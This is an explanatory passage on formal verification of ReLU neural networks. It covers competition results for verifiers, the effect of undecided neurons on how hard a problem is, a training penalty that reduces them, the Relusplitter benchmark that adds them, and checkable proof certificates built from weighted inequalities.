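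SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Some of that gap comes from weaker hardware and from problem sets it could not handle, but the lack of branching probably explains a large part. The star-set program nnenum, which can propagate sets exactly, also ran without a graphics processor and entered only 13 problem sets, so its score understates how well it performs on small networks. Exact region walks can still do better on some problems with few inputs, as Hyperlyve did with the robot arm.

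Some image classifiers remain difficult even for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues describe a test on six networks trained to be provably robust, in which the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. On the hardest network, it timed out on 14% of problems.

### What makes a problem hard

None of the 13 program descriptions in the 2026 report mentions using regions' facet counts to predict how hard a problem will be. Counting one region's facets exactly requires solving an LP per neuron, whereas bound propagation needs almost no extra computation to identify the neurons that may be undecided. A verifier may have to branch on those neurons. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expected a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to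 verify than one with 200 neurons, all undecided.

They therefore trained networks to have fewer undecided neurons. For each neuron they added the penalty

−tanh(1 + u · l)

to the training objective, where l and u are quick estimates of the neuron's range around a training image. If the neuron is undecided, u · l is negative. With l = −1 and u = 2 the penalty is 0.76, while with l = 1 and u = 3 it is almost −1. Geometrically, the penalty pushes folds away from the training images.

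This made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster. On one set of digit classifiers, the average time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds per image, and the share of images verified within two minutes rose from 92% to 94%. Making the weights sparse had already helped even more, since without it the verifier proved robustness for only 19% of the images it tried, even with an hour for each.

One of the competition's problem sets, Relusplitter, does the opposite. Kaulen and colleagues explain that it takes an existing network and makes some of its decided neurons undecided without changing the function. For example, a neuron that is always on outputs z, and

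z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

for any constant c. If c lies inside the neuron's range, this replaces one decided neuron with two undecided ones. The property is just as true as before but harder to prove, so difficulty depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, and verifiers contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one. A false claim of safety counts as wrong only if another program finds a valid counterexample, so some may go unnoticed.

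*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that verifiers output certificates that a small, separate program can check. A certificate is a list of non-negative fractions, one for each inequality in the problem. The checker multiplies each inequality by its fraction and adds the results. If the sum is the desired bound or a stronger one, the proof is valid.

For the case where the second neuron is off, a certificate for h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 1 is:

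| Fraction | Inequality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2 | h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2 |
| 1/2 | x ≤ 1 | x/2 ≤ 1/2 |
| 2 | −h₂ ≤ 0 | −2h₂ ≤ 0 |

The contributions add up to h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 1. The checker works with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the numbers. Another kind of certificate shows that a subproblem has no solutions by combining its inequalities into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Gokavarapu proves that the number of nonzero fractions such a certificate needs is at most the number of variables plus one, however many inequalities there are.

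A complete proof needs a certificate for every subproblem left at the end of branch and bound. It must also justify the limits l and u behind each triangle, since the first inequality in the table is valid only if x stays between −1 and 1. Long searches can therefore produce very large proofs. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs of safety as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Exact certificates apply to the network as a mathematical function. A computer running the network rounds numbers, so the output can differ slightly from the function's exact value, and a property that holds by a very small margin may fail in use.
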